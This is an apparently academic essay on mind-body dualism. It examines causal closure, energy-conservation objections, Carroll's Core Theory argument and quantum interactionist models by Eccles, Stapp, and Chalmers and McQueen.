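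If a dualist tried to avoid mentioning neurons by listing every arrangement of particles that could make up the right pattern of firing, the list would be enormous, because no two episodes of seeing red involve the same particles in the same places. The arrangements would also have nothing in common at the level of particles.

Schaffer sees four ways out, all of which he considers costly:

- Dualists could accept basic laws about complicated properties. Schaffer thinks this would weaken their claim to be scientific.
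- They could give particles simple experiences and add principles by which these combine into ours. If the principles are laws of nature, they will have to mention complicated arrangements, so the problem returns. If they hold with necessity, physicalists can ask why they may not use necessary principles to get from the brain to experience directly.
- They could have a separate law for each arrangement of particles. Each law would be simple on its physical side, but there would be a vast number of them, and it would be a coincidence that they all led to the same experience.
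- They could hold that information is the basic stuff of physics, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed, and use integrated information theory to link it to experience. Schaffer objects that phi and the related quantities are still complicated, so they are no better suited to a basic law than neurons are.

The first way out seems to require the fewest concessions. Schaffer bases his requirement on laws that connect physical things with other physical things, and a law that connects physical things with experience might be different. He also accepts that physicists sometimes allow a derived quantity into a basic law if it has an exact definition, as acceleration does in Newton's F = ma. Phi has an exact definition too, so the dispute may be about how complex a basic law can be. But Chalmers shares some of Schaffer's unease. He has written that it would be odd for basic laws to connect complex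 functional organisation to experience, and that he expects simpler laws to underlie that connection.

Even if a dualist finds a suitable P for one experience, many others remain to be covered. Chalmers hopes the basic laws will be few enough to print on a T-shirt. That would require arranging all possible experiences in a single order, and the philosopher Robert Adams doubted that the taste of anise has any place between blue and the smell of hydrogen sulphide. Colour is more promising, because researchers can already map how similar colours look to one another, and a short formula might link positions on the map to patterns of neural firing.

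The inverted spectrum makes it hard to specify the experience side of the law. Since nobody can check whether red looks the same to two people, Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019) allows a theory to refer to such a quality only by a label that applies to one person at a time. A dualist's law could therefore state where red sits on the colour map, but it could only label how red looks, which is what dualists say physics leaves out.

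### What a physicalist owes

Physicalists do not have to state several of the eight items. If the experience of red is activity in the woman's brain, or consists in it, her experience affects her tongue in whatever way that activity does. Nothing has to tie her experience to her brain, and there is no extra energy to account for.

Physicalists still have to supply the second item, because they must say which brain activity is the experience of red and whether a creature with a different kind of brain could have that experience. They must also explain why the link between brain activity and experience seems arbitrary, which dualists don't have to do because they think it really is arbitrary. The physicalists' account must also fit the evidence from the same patients.

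Schaffer thinks physicalists can meet this demand more easily than dualists can. In his version of physicalism, brain states *ground* experiences, meaning that experiences are not basic and exist because of the brain states. Chemical facts about a person's cells ground the fact that she is alive in the same way. Complicated states often ground others, so the complexity of neurons is not a problem. But he admits that the T-shirt problem remains, because the principles by which brain states ground experiences should also be few and simple, and nobody knows what they are. He suggests that physicalists who identify each experience with a brain state may do better here, since identities need not form a system. That would make the theory easier to defend, but it could leave us with a very long list of identities and no way to predict a new one from the others.

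### Can the link be a brute fact?

Feldman complains that people who say the mind arises from the brain have not explained how. Christof Koch has asked a similar question, and Whittenberger (2026), in *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, replies to him: "It just does! It is a brute fact." Whittenberger believes that neurons produce consciousness when enough of them are wired in a certain way, and that there is nothing further to explain. He compares this to the existence of the universe.

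He has a point, since every explanation stops somewhere. Newton's law of gravity was a brute fact for more than two centuries, and Chalmers's psychophysical laws would be brute facts too. But Newton's law was precise enough for astronomers to calculate where a planet would be next year, while "wired in a certain way" does not specify which wiring goes with which experience. If it is a brute fact that red goes with one kind of brain activity, we can stop asking why, but someone still has to find out which kind. Whittenberger agrees that this work lies ahead, and imagines a "brainscope" of billions of tiny robots attached to neurons that would reveal the pattern of activity for each experience.

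Whittenberger's version also makes a stronger claim than Chalmers's. He calls himself a dualist because he thinks mental processes differ from the brain processes that produce them, but he also says the link between them could not have been otherwise. If he means that no possible world contains the wiring without the experience, then the physical facts necessitate experience, and most philosophers would call him a physicalist who accepts a brute necessity. If he means only that the link holds under the actual laws of nature, he is a property dualist. He would then have to say whether mental processes also affect the brain, which he could not learn from a brainscope that recorded only which experience went with which pattern of brain activity.

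## How an experience could change what a brain does

An interactionist believes that the look of a rose can help make someone say "red". The usual objection is that physical causes already account for the word, leaving no causal role for the look of the rose.

### The argument from causal closure

The objection has three premises:

1. Experiences have physical effects, such as the movements of a woman's lips and tongue when she says "red".
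2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

If all three are true, experiences are physical. White (2017), in *Conservation Laws and Interactionist Dualism*, calls this the exclusion argument and names Jaegwon Kim as its most vocal recent defender.

Premise 2 is the causal closure of the physical. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, it needs adjusting because some events, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, have no sufficient cause. Defenders then say that physical causes fix the chances of every physical event. Premise 3 allows for occasional coincidences, such as two assassins firing fatal shots at the same man at the same instant. But if closure held and experiences were separate causes, a similar kind of double causation would occur every time anyone acted on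 what she saw.

Kim aimed the argument mainly at physicalists who think that experiences depend on brain states without being identical to them. He argued that if the brain state is enough to produce the word "red", the experience can contribute only if it is identical to that brain state. Many physicalists answer that two causes do not compete if one consists in the other. When a clay pot falls and dents the floor, the clay dents it too, but there is only one impact. Dualists can't use this answer, because they deny that experience consists in brain activity.

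In 2005 Kim concluded that physicalism is not completely true. He argued that beliefs and desires can be identified with physical states through their causes and effects, but that the look of red cannot, and so has no effects. He made an exception for the similarities and differences between such qualities, which help people tell red from green.

Epiphenomenalists reject premise 1 and physicalists accept the conclusion. Interactionists usually reject premise 2, so they need to examine the evidence for it.

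### How closure came to seem obvious

In 2001 David Papineau argued that belief in closure is fairly recent. Descartes held that the sum of every body's size times its speed never changes. That sum ignores direction, so a soul could apparently steer particles in the brain without affecting it. Leibniz pointed out that momentum, which includes direction, is conserved, and concluded that souls do not act on bodies at all. Newton's physics then again allowed minds to affect bodies, because it describes how bodies respond to forces without limiting how many kinds of force there are. A physiologist could therefore add a vital or mental force.

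Hermann von Helmholtz's 1847 work on the conservation of energy made vital forces harder to believe in. He argued that if a vital force could briefly cancel a body's weight, someone could lift the body without doing any work, let the weight return and get useful work out of the fall. Repeating this would give a perpetual motion machine. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* mentions that Helmholtz had signed an oath as a student, in blood according to legend, that only ordinary physical and chemical forces are active in living things.

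A special force could still exist if it conserved energy. Papineau thinks physiology did more to rule out such forces in the first half of the twentieth century, when researchers explained processes in living cells, including the nerve impulse, by ordinary chemistry and electricity. Closure became widely accepted in the 1950s, about when Place and Smart proposed the identity theory.

White finds two arguments in Papineau and rejects both. The first is that forces such as friction have turned out to consist of a few basic forces, so a mental force probably would too. White replies that physicists have sometimes added to the list of basic forces, as they did with the two nuclear forces. The second is that nobody has found anything in living tissue that ordinary forces can't explain. White replies that neuroscience is too young for this to mean much. This reply is more convincing for a whole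 working brain than for single cells, whose spikes physiologists can predict well from the flow of ions. An interactionist can say that minds act on cells only in a conscious brain, but then the evidence from isolated cells neither supports nor refutes that view.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* also denies that the laws of physics logically imply closure. A fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane before it can attack a bomber helps cause the destruction of the bomber's target, though she never touches the target. Similarly, in a world physically just like ours, one non-physical influence could always be about to stop a certain billiard ball while another always prevented the first from doing so. The second influence would help cause the ball to reach the pocket without violating any physical law. Sophie Gibb has proposed that minds act on brains in a similar way.

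So closure does not follow from physics alone. But on this proposal, the woman says "red" exactly when her neurons would have made her say it anyway, and her experience matters only because it prevents an interference that nobody has any reason to believe in.

### Whether closure is a legitimate assumption

Some critics think closure does not make sense. *Causal Stance* (2026) and *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) point out that the equations of physics connect a system's states at different times but do not represent one state as causing another. On a leading account, a cause is something one could manipulate to change something else, and the equations contain no such notion. "Physical cause" would then have no meaning within physics.

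However, closure can be stated without the word "cause". In 2005 Barbara Montero and Papineau proposed that earlier physical conditions and laws determine every physical event, to the extent that anything determines it. Interactionists disagree with this version too.

*Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem* (2024) objects to the quantum version of closure because quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of outcomes, and it is a further assumption that nothing else selects which one occurs. The objection is correct, but it leaves experience a limited role. If a given brain state always comes with the same experience, and the experience never changes the probability that physics assigns to that state, then the experience can't make a person any more likely to say "red" than the brain state already did.

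Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, offer a proof that closure is "unscientific". Researchers have to store or transmit every experimental result physically, for instance as magnetised spots on a disk, ink on paper or the sound of a spoken answer, so physical events determine what the result is. A theory of consciousness that obeys closure must leave natural science's account of physical events unchanged. Any two such theories therefore make the same predictions about physical events, and so about every possible result, which means no experiment can tell them apart.

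The Cogitate project's results contradicted some predictions of two theories, but those predictions were about brain activity. Kleiner and Hartmann accept that an experiment can show that a theory is wrong about the brain. But once researchers agree on everything the brain does, no further recording can show which parts of that activity are conscious.

That is a real limit, similar to the one Kriegel found when he tried to separate causation from constitution. But it does not show that closure is false, and calling closure "unscientific" is misleading because experiments can test it. If someone found neurons firing in a way that no physical influence could explain, that would be strong evidence against closure. Researchers can also choose between theories on grounds other than prediction, such as simplicity. A physicalist might add that the experience should be among the causes of the person's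 reports, which would rule out some candidates for what the experience is.

### Where the energy would come from

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett argued that interactionism conflicts with physics directly. Changing the path of any particle takes energy, he wrote, and a non-physical mind has none to give. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, state the argument like this:

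1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

The amount of energy in a brain changes all the time, since blood brings in sugar and carries away heat. Energy is conserved there if the amount changes only by what crosses the brain's surface. In modern physics, energy is conserved in this sense in every region of space, however small.

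The mathematician Emmy Noether showed in 1918 why conservation laws hold. Her theorem covers theories that physicists can derive from the principle of least action, a rule that yields the equations of motion and is the usual starting point for a basic theory. Under the theorem, each continuous symmetry, a change that leaves the laws as they were, comes with a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved, and if they are the same in all places, momentum is conserved.

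A falling ball shows the connection. If its mass is m, its speed v, its height z and the strength of gravity g, its energy is

E = ½mv² + mgz

As the ball falls, the second term shrinks and the first grows by the same amount, so E stays constant. If g changes with time, however, E changes at the rate

dE/dt = mz × dg/dt

Suppose g is 5 m/s² in the morning and 10 m/s² in the afternoon. Lifting a one-kilogram ball by one metre in the morning takes 5 joules, and letting it fall in the afternoon releases 10. This is essentially Helmholtz's perpetual motion machine. The extra energy appears because the law is now different in the afternoon than in the morning.

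In *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, Pitts (2019) uses changing gravity as a simple model of a soul. Gravity appears in the equations as an outside influence on matter, but has no energy or governing equation of its own.

### Why the objection assumes its conclusion

Noether also proved the converse, that a conserved quantity implies a symmetry, so conservation fails where the symmetry fails. If a woman's mind acts on her brain, it does so only during her lifetime and inside her head. The laws governing her brain would then vary with time and place, so neither energy nor momentum would be conserved there.

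Cucu and Pitts therefore accept premise 1, which many dualists have tried to deny, and reject premise 2. In physics, energy is conserved where nothing from outside breaks the symmetry. Anyone who assumes that it is conserved in the woman's brain already assumes that no mind acts there, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The critic can answer that conservation has passed every test so far. Interactionists reply that those tests involved things like steam engines and stars, where nobody expected a mind to interfere. The philosopher Mario Bunge feared in 1980 that physics, chemistry, biology and even economics would collapse if minds could create energy. But conservation holds place by place, so a small failure in someone's head would not make it fail in a refrigerator, and engineers routinely study systems disturbed from outside.

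So the old objection does not prove interactionism false. But interactionists now have to accept that energy and momentum are not exactly conserved in brains, and someone could in principle look for the discrepancy.

If an experience added a little energy to the brain, measurements on whole people would not reveal it. Around 1900 Wilbur Atwater kept volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food to within about one per cent. Raising the voltage of a resting nerve cell enough to make it fire takes roughly a ten-trillionth of a joule. Doing this a billion times a second would add only about 0.0001 joules a second to the roughly 20 the brain already uses, far too little for Atwater to detect.

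Pitts thinks it would be more practical to check whether nerve cells follow the known equations than to measure their energy. He regards neuroscience as a much more serious threat to interactionism than conservation laws. He cites the neuroscientist Peter Clarke, who thought the evidence allowed at most for a soul that acts on the brain in a few special cases, such as free choice. David Wilson calculated in 1999 that the smallest disturbance that could influence a nerve cell would be too large for quantum uncertainty to hide. But Cucu suspects that the known physical causes of voluntary action leave a gap that a mind might fill.

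### Trying to balance the books

Other interactionists have tried to keep energy conserved. In 1925 C. D. Broad suggested that the mind might decide how much of the body's chemical energy turns into movement at a given moment, without adding any. Cucu and Pitts reply that the mind would still be acting at particular times and places, so conservation would fail anyway, by the converse of Noether's theorem. If energy vanished in one part of the brain and an equal amount appeared in another, the total would stay the same, but the local conservation law would fail in both places because the energy wouldn't travel through the space between them.

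In 1992 E. J. Lowe suggested that the mind might slightly alter a constant of nature, such as the charge of the electron, inside the brain. Cucu and Pitts worked through a simple case and found that energy is not conserved whenever the constant changes over time, just as it is not conserved when gravity changes.

White thinks the mind might have its own energy, which it exchanges with the brain. If energy with no physical source appeared in a brain whenever a certain mental event occurred, physicists could attribute it to that event. Wolfgang Pauli made a similar move in 1930, when he proposed an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to disappear in radioactive decay. But the neutrino had to obey equations like those of other particles, and physicists eventually detected it. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram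 weight moving at two metres a second. They argue that "mental energy" is only a label until someone describes the mind mathematically.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, seemed to offer another reply to the objection that a mind acting on the brain would violate energy conservation. Most physicists think that gravitational energy has no definite location, so the theory has no ordinary law of energy conservation at each point. Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins independently concluded that there is no such law for minds to violate. Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, argues that the theory makes interactionism harder to defend.

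Einstein's equations require the contributions of matter and gravity to be consistent at every point, and an outside influence that varies from place to place breaks this consistency. Pitts worked out the simplest case, in which the mind's influence is a single number at each point of space and time, and found that the number must be the same everywhere and at all times. No human mind acts equally on its own brain and on distant galaxies, so the number must be zero.

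Unlike the old energy objection, this one does not start by assuming that minds do nothing. Pitts says it weakens as the model of the mind's influence becomes more complicated. Closer To Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism* adds that, in his view, its strength depends on what else a person believes, and that it will not impress someone who already thinks mind is more basic than matter, as many theists do. That makes it a weak argument against most actual interactionists, but an interactionist who wants to avoid it in physics still has to produce a more complicated model that works.

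### Rewriting the physics of the brain

Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws governing the matter in brains, so anyone who thinks experience changes what a brain does must say how those laws are wrong. His argument doesn't rely on conservation laws.

These laws make up the Core Theory, which covers the known particles and forces, including gravity where it is weak. Experiments have confirmed it for interactions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. The chemical reactions in a brain involve less than 10² electronvolts. The theory could fail in brains because of the energies involved only if physicists were wrong about its range by a factor of a billion. Carroll argues that if an undiscovered particle or force could affect a nerve cell, experiments would have detected it long ago.

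He describes two ways to change the theory. The first concerns chance. For each possible outcome a of a measurement, quantum mechanics supplies a number ψ_a, called the amplitude, and the probability of the outcome is the square of its size:

p(a) = |ψ_a|²

A dualist could replace this rule with

p(a) = f(ψ_a, M_a)

where M_a stands for something mental. Some chemical reactions in the woman's brain might then go slightly faster when she sees red. Laboratory tests of the standard rule might never detect the change, because they use equipment that has no experiences.

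The second way is to let the masses and charges of particles depend on the situation S that they are in:

m → m(S), q → q(S)

If S included what the woman is experiencing, her experience could change the electrical forces in her nerve cells.

Carroll objects that nobody has filled in the details of either change, though he does not claim that either is impossible. A dualist would have to define M or S, say how it changes over time, and write down the function f or the dependence of m and q on S. The dualist would also have to say whether energy still balances, perhaps through an exchange with a "mental sector". These demands overlap with the eight items that any account of interaction has to state, and they separate the proposal from the vaguer suggestion that quantum chance leaves room for the mind. The mind can influence what the woman says through M only if M changes the odds of quantum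 outcomes, and that would replace a law of quantum mechanics.

### Happy electrons and crowded brains

Carroll then asks whether the mental quantity could vary independently of the physical ones. If it can't, he argues, we can leave it out, because a chain from brain state to mental state to behaviour predicts the same behaviour as a direct link from brain state to behaviour. This shows only that we don't need the mental state to predict behaviour. If a virus causes pneumonia and the pneumonia kills the patient, we can predict the death from the virus alone, but the pneumonia still killed him. Carroll's point is stronger when the Core Theory already predicts the behaviour, because the mental step then adds nothing to what the particles would have done.

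If the mental quantity can vary independently, it should show up in experiments. Carroll imagines that electrons can be "happy" or "sad" as well as having spin, a physical property with two possible values. When physicists calculate how electrons scatter off one another, they add up contributions from every state an electron can be in, so extra states would change the result. These calculations match experiment when they include only the known states. Similarly, an atomic orbital holds at most two electrons, one for each value of spin. If electrons could also be happy or sad, it would hold four, and the periodic table would look quite different. A dualist can say that mental states do not behave like physical ones in this respect, but then she has to explain how they do behave.

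Perhaps the new effects appear only when matter is organised in a complicated way, as it is in a brain. On this version of strong emergence, wholes influence their parts in ways that the laws governing the parts do not predict. Carroll replies that in the Core Theory a particle responds only to the fields at its own location. He wrote in an earlier blog post, *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, that being in a nail, a brain or interstellar space affects an electron's behaviour only through those fields. A brain is also sparse by the standards of particle physics. It contains about 10²⁷ particles, but if we divide it into cubes whose sides are one Compton wavelength of the electron (a natural length for the quantum physics of electrons), there are about 10³² cubes, so fewer than one in 100,000 would contain a particle.

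Carroll accepts that collider experiments, which involve a few particles at a time, don't directly rule out a law that takes effect only in something as complicated as a brain. Pitts's main reply is that a new term in the equations could be zero in every accelerator and still matter in brains. He compares relying on accelerators to a drunk looking for his keys under the street light instead of where he dropped them. He adds that quantum field theory in curved space-time is already a working theory of how quantum fields behave under an outside influence that varies from place to place. So a mind that acted on electrons would not overthrow everything physicists know.

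Pitts is right that accelerator results do not settle what happens in brains. But the law he leaves open would single out brains, unlike any law physicists have found so far, and Schaffer thinks no basic law should do that. It would also need evidence from brains, and Carroll says there is basically none. Carroll agrees that experiments could test the question and thinks a positive result would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics.

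Carroll wrote his paper for a journal issue about *Galileo's Error* (2019), a book by the philosopher Philip Goff. Goff does not want to change the equations. As a Russellian monist, he thinks the intrinsic nature of matter is a form of consciousness. He can reply to Carroll that experience therefore has many effects, because it is what has mass and charge.

This gives experience a causal role without breaking any law of physics, but it is less clear that it gives one to the *look* of red. The movements of the woman's tongue follow from how mass and charge behave, and on Goff's view something with a different inner nature could presumably behave the same way. If so, she would have said "red" whatever the rose looked like to her.

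### If experience changes nothing

A dualist's remaining option is to leave physics unchanged and accept that experience has no physical effects. Carroll calls this "passive mentalism" and thinks it undermines itself. The woman's remark that the rose is a lovely red is a physical event, and so is everything anyone has ever said or written about consciousness. If experience has no physical effects, none of these events happened because of what anyone experienced. Carroll compares a person, on this view, to a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff" whose contents cannot affect anything she says.

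David Lewis posed this as a dilemma for anyone persuaded by the argument about Mary. If the look of red has no effects, it does not even help cause Mary's cry of surprise when she sees the rose. If it does have effects, physics as we know it is wrong, and Lewis thought it rash to bet on that. Pitts replies that accepting such effects means betting against neuroscience, which might still be rash, but not against physics.

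*In Defence of Interactionism* argues that if epiphenomenalism is true, whether a person is justified in judging that she sees red does not depend on her experience of red. This would be strange, since the experience seems to be the best evidence she could have.

Epiphenomenalists have two answers. Jackson gave one in 1982, when he still held the view. Someone who reads in one newspaper that a football team won has good reason to believe that another newspaper reported the win too, even if neither copied the other, because the match caused both reports. On this view, activity in the woman's brain likewise causes both her experience and her words, so her words are good evidence of the experience even though it didn't cause them.

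The newspaper comparison works only if we already know that a person's words and her experience go together. A reader can buy both newspapers and check, but nobody can compare a person's words with her experience except by relying on what she says or thinks, and a zombie, which has no experience, could give Jackson's answer word for word and be wrong.

Chalmers avoids this difficulty. He thinks the woman's direct awareness of her experience justifies her belief in it, even if the experience did not cause the belief. A zombie makes the same sounds, but it lacks the experience, so its belief has no such justification.

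This may explain how the woman knows that the rose looks red to her, but it does not explain why she says so. If closure holds and experience is not physical, Chalmers would have written the same books about consciousness even if he had never experienced anything. In 1996 he accepted this consequence as strange but not contradictory.

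## Four proposals held against the list

Interactionists have to say where in the brain experience makes a difference, and few have tried. Four proposals are unusually specific. Three rely on quantum mechanics: one by John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck, one by the physicist Henry Stapp, and one by Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. The fourth, by the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, relies on a field that the cortex produces.

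Quantum mechanics attracts interactionists because it gives only probabilities for many events, which seems to leave something for a mind to settle. In Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's quantum theory, gravity collapses quantum states inside nerve cells, and the collapse itself is the conscious event. Nothing non-physical acts on the brain, so the theory is not interactionist.

### Beck and Eccles: changing the odds at a synapse

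When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium ions flow in, and one of the small packets of transmitter there, called vesicles, may empty onto the next cell, though often none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) describes Beck and Eccles's 1992 explanation, in which release depends on a particle-like disturbance crossing an energy barrier by tunnelling, a quantum process in which a particle sometimes gets past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Their model gives release probabilities between 0 and 0.7, in line with measurements. *Quantum Processes in the Brain* (Beck and Eccles, 1998) describes the trigger as the transfer of an electron in the membrane of the synapse.

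Only something very light can tunnel this way. By the simplest formula, an electron with 0.05 electronvolts too little energy to clear a barrier one nanometre thick gets through about one time in ten. A calcium ion, some 73,000 times heavier, practically never does. Beck and Eccles calculated that the disturbance must have an effective mass below ten electron masses.

For the mental half of the theory, Eccles divided the mind into units called psychons and paired each with a dendron, a bundle of the long branches of cortical cells. An intention works by "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", the release of transmitter from a vesicle, in the right dendrons.

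A small change in the odds of release can matter if it happens at many synapses together. Suppose a cell fires when 50 vesicles empty onto it at about the same moment, and spikes have just reached 200 of its synapses, each with a 20 per cent chance of release. On average 40 vesicles empty, and the cell fires about one time in twenty. If the mind raises the chance to 25 per cent at all 200 synapses, the cell fires about half the time, but raising it at only one synapse changes almost nothing. To make a woman say "red", then, her mind might have to steer hundreds of thousands of synapses within a few milliseconds without affecting their neighbours.

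Beck suggested ways for order to arise from random events at separate synapses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia calls this an unsolved problem. The physicist Matthew Fisher has since proposed that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms in different nerve cells could be entangled, a quantum link that would make the cells release transmitter together. Researchers can test this by swapping one lithium isotope for another, since the two should disturb the nuclei differently. But even if Fisher is right, the link would be physical, and the mind would still have to choose which cells to use.

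Thermal noise is a further difficulty. Peter Clarke, in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014), asked how much energy a mind could add within the limits of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which allows an event of short duration to have a slightly indefinite energy. Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes him as giving 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules for an event lasting 10 milliseconds, and as saying that the thermal energy of molecules is nine orders of magnitude greater. The standard formula gives an even smaller figure:

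ΔE ≈ ħ / 2Δt = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / (2 × 0.01) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³³ joules

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Thermal energy at body temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, nearly a trillion times more. If some process in the brain amplified the mind's nudge, it would presumably amplify the noise as well.

Beck and Eccles can answer that tunnelling is a different kind of quantum chance and does not depend on this allowance. Clarke accepts that other kinds can have much larger effects, but says that nobody has shown them to play a part in the brain. The irregular release of vesicles does not show that they do. Weber (2005), in *Indeterminism in Neurobiology*, points out that ion channels, the pores that let ions through the membrane, open and close irregularly, but that a model without chance fits the recordings as well as one based on chance. He also cites evidence in Eccles's favour that the opening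 of a single channel can be enough to make a cultured nerve cell fire.

Eccles appealed to quantum mechanics mainly to explain how the mind could act without using energy. But a brain's average energy is the sum of the energies of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If releasing neurotransmitter and not releasing it differ in energy, changing their probabilities changes the average. Cucu and Pitts add that it is not obvious how the uncertainty relations fit with the exact conservation of energy and momentum in quantum field theory.

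In 2013 Farran Briggs, George Mangun and Martin Usrey reported a result that Eccles might have predicted. They electrically stimulated cells in the visual relay of monkeys' thalamus and recorded from V1. A pulse was more likely to make the V1 cell fire when the monkey was attending to the part of the scene that the cell responds to. However, transmitters such as acetylcholine could produce this effect, and the experiment could not show that anything non-physical contributed. Eccles would need a change in the probability of transmitter release that remains when every chemical influence is held fixed. He specified what interacts and which physical quantity changes, but not how much it changes or which dendron corresponds to the look of red.

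### Stapp: holding a brain state in place

Stapp objected that if minds could alter quantum probabilities, people could in principle send messages backwards in time. He wanted to leave the probabilities unchanged, so his model relies on the effects of measuring a quantum system repeatedly. *Quantum physics in neuroscience and psychology* (Schwartz, Stapp and Beauregard, 2005) presents the model to neuroscientists.

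Suppose a system starts in state A and, left alone, will have changed completely into state B after one second. Quantum mechanics gives the chance of still finding it in A after a fraction f of that second as cos²(90° × f). Each measurement that finds it in A starts the process again from the beginning. With n evenly spaced measurements, the chance that every one of them finds it in A is

p = [cos²(90°/n)]ⁿ

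| Measurements in the second | Chance that the system stays in A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect, after the Greek philosopher who argued that an arrow in flight never moves. Wayne Itano and colleagues demonstrated it in 1990 with trapped beryllium ions. Their measurements were pulses of laser light, so the effect does not require anyone's attention.

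In Stapp's model, calcium ions enter nerve endings through channels less than a nanometre wide, which makes their sideways motion uncertain. It is therefore also uncertain whether a given ion reaches the site that triggers the release of a vesicle. Because the same holds at trillions of nerve endings, the brain's quantum state comes to include many possible actions at once, such as saying "red" and saying "crimson". Each action has a template, a pattern of activity that tends to produce the action if it lasts long enough. The mind asks, in effect, whether the template for "red" is active, and nature answers yes or no according to the usual quantum probabilities. If the answer is yes, the mind can make an effort and ask again at short intervals, which holds the template in place until the person speaks.

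Effort controls only how fast a person asks the questions. Schwartz and colleagues suppose that this rate has an upper limit, though they give no figure. They use the limit to explain why people plan actions one at a time and why mental exertion reduces grip strength. An ordinary neural account can also explain such limits, since two tasks may need the same cells.

Calcium ions are a doubtful source of quantum uncertainty. Squeezing one through a channel half a nanometre wide makes its sideways speed uncertain by one or two metres a second, whereas heat gives it a sideways speed of around 250. Stapp can answer that he needs only some large quantum effect in the brain and that the ions are an example.

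The more serious difficulty is decoherence. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, they quickly pick up traces of its state, and its alternative states stop interfering with one another. The cosmologist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that a nerve cell that was both firing and not firing would decohere in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that a combination of states in a microtubule, one of the protein tubes in Penrose and Hameroff's theory, would do so in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Nerve cells take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Scott Hagan and colleagues replied in 2002 that a corrected calculation for microtubules gives 10 to 100 microseconds, and some argue for up to a tenth of a second under special assumptions. Those corrections do not apply to Stapp's templates, which involve whole networks of cells.

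The mathematics shows why this matters. Let S be the state of the brain and P the operation that keeps only the part in which the template is active. S has four parts:

S = PSP + (1 − P)S(1 − P) + PS(1 − P) + (1 − P)SP

The first part stands for "yes" and the second for "no". The last two describe interference between them. The mind's question removes the interference parts and leaves the other two. But decoherence also removes them if the surroundings carry traces of whether the template is active. If decoherence has already done this billions of times between one of the mind's questions and the next, the next question changes nothing. Danko Georgiev raised an objection of this kind in 2012.

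Schwartz and colleagues accept that decoherence is strong, but say that their model already allows for it. They argue that decoherence leaves the brain in a mixture of almost classical alternatives, and that something must still pick one of them. This reply supports the mind's role in *choosing* a question, but not its power to hold a template in place, which is the only way effort acts on the brain in the model. Stapp also supposed that the question picks out large, stable oscillations, like the vibrations of a drumhead, which the surroundings might monitor less closely. He would have to show that repeated questions can hold such oscillations in place, and how many questions a second that would take.

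The mathematics of the Zeno effect does fit one fact about seeing. When people look at a line drawing of a cube, the cube seems to flip in depth every few seconds. Harald Atmanspacher and colleagues modelled the flips with equations like those above and correctly predicted how the average time between flips relates to two shorter time scales in perception. But their model describes what people see, and the brain activity behind it could be entirely classical.

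Stapp's model leaves little role for the experience of seeing a rose. Schwartz and colleagues call an event passive if it takes little or no effort, and concede that it is very hard to identify any effect of passive events apart from awareness itself. Someone who glances at a rose and sees red makes no effort, so her experience would have no identifiable effect on her brain. The model also only partly determines what effort does, because it treats the choice of question as free and offers no law for it. In 2015 Stapp proposed that nature's answers are biased towards what observers value. This changes the odds of those answers, which he had criticised Eccles for doing.

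### Chalmers and McQueen: experience that resists superposition

Quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. A system left alone evolves smoothly and can enter a superposition, a combination of states such as "here" and "there". When someone measures it, it collapses into one of those states. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, and in the 1960s Eugene Wigner suggested that it requires a conscious observer. In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, Chalmers and McQueen (2021) tried to turn this suggestion into a theory with equations.

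They began with the idea that a state of consciousness can never be in a superposition. If a person looks at a particle in a superposition, her brain would enter a superposition of the states for seeing "here" and seeing "there". Her experience cannot be in a superposition, so brain and particle collapse together.

This version fails because of the Zeno effect, on which Stapp relies. Consider a person in dreamless sleep who is about to wake. After the first instant, her brain's state is almost entirely "asleep" with a tiny part "awake". Since the two parts differ in consciousness, the state collapses at once, almost certainly to "asleep". The same happens at every later instant, as if the number of measurements in the table had become infinite. She would never wake up, and consciousness could never have begun in a universe that started without it.

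Chalmers and McQueen therefore allow conscious states to be in superpositions, but make these unstable. They borrow from continuous spontaneous localisation, a theory in which superpositions fade gradually and at random without any measurement. To apply it they need a physical quantity that measures consciousness, and they use phi from integrated information theory. In a simple version, the interference between two states with phi values Φ₁ and Φ₂ fades at the rate

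(λ/2) × (Φ₁ − Φ₂)²

where λ is a new constant of nature. A brain that is slightly more awake in one part of the superposition than in the other collapses slowly, so the person has time to wake. Large differences disappear quickly. The constant must be small enough to let people wake and large enough to explain why nobody ever seems to see a superposition.

However, a brain seeing red and a brain seeing green might have the same phi, in which case a superposition of the two would last. Chalmers and McQueen's remedy is to tie collapse to the whole structure of causes and effects that the theory identifies with an experience, not only to phi. Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, doubts that human brains need this remedy. Two experiences would have exactly equal phi only if their brain states were mirror images, and Kent thinks this is unlikely for states of seeing different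 colours. The asymmetry of human colour space supports this view.

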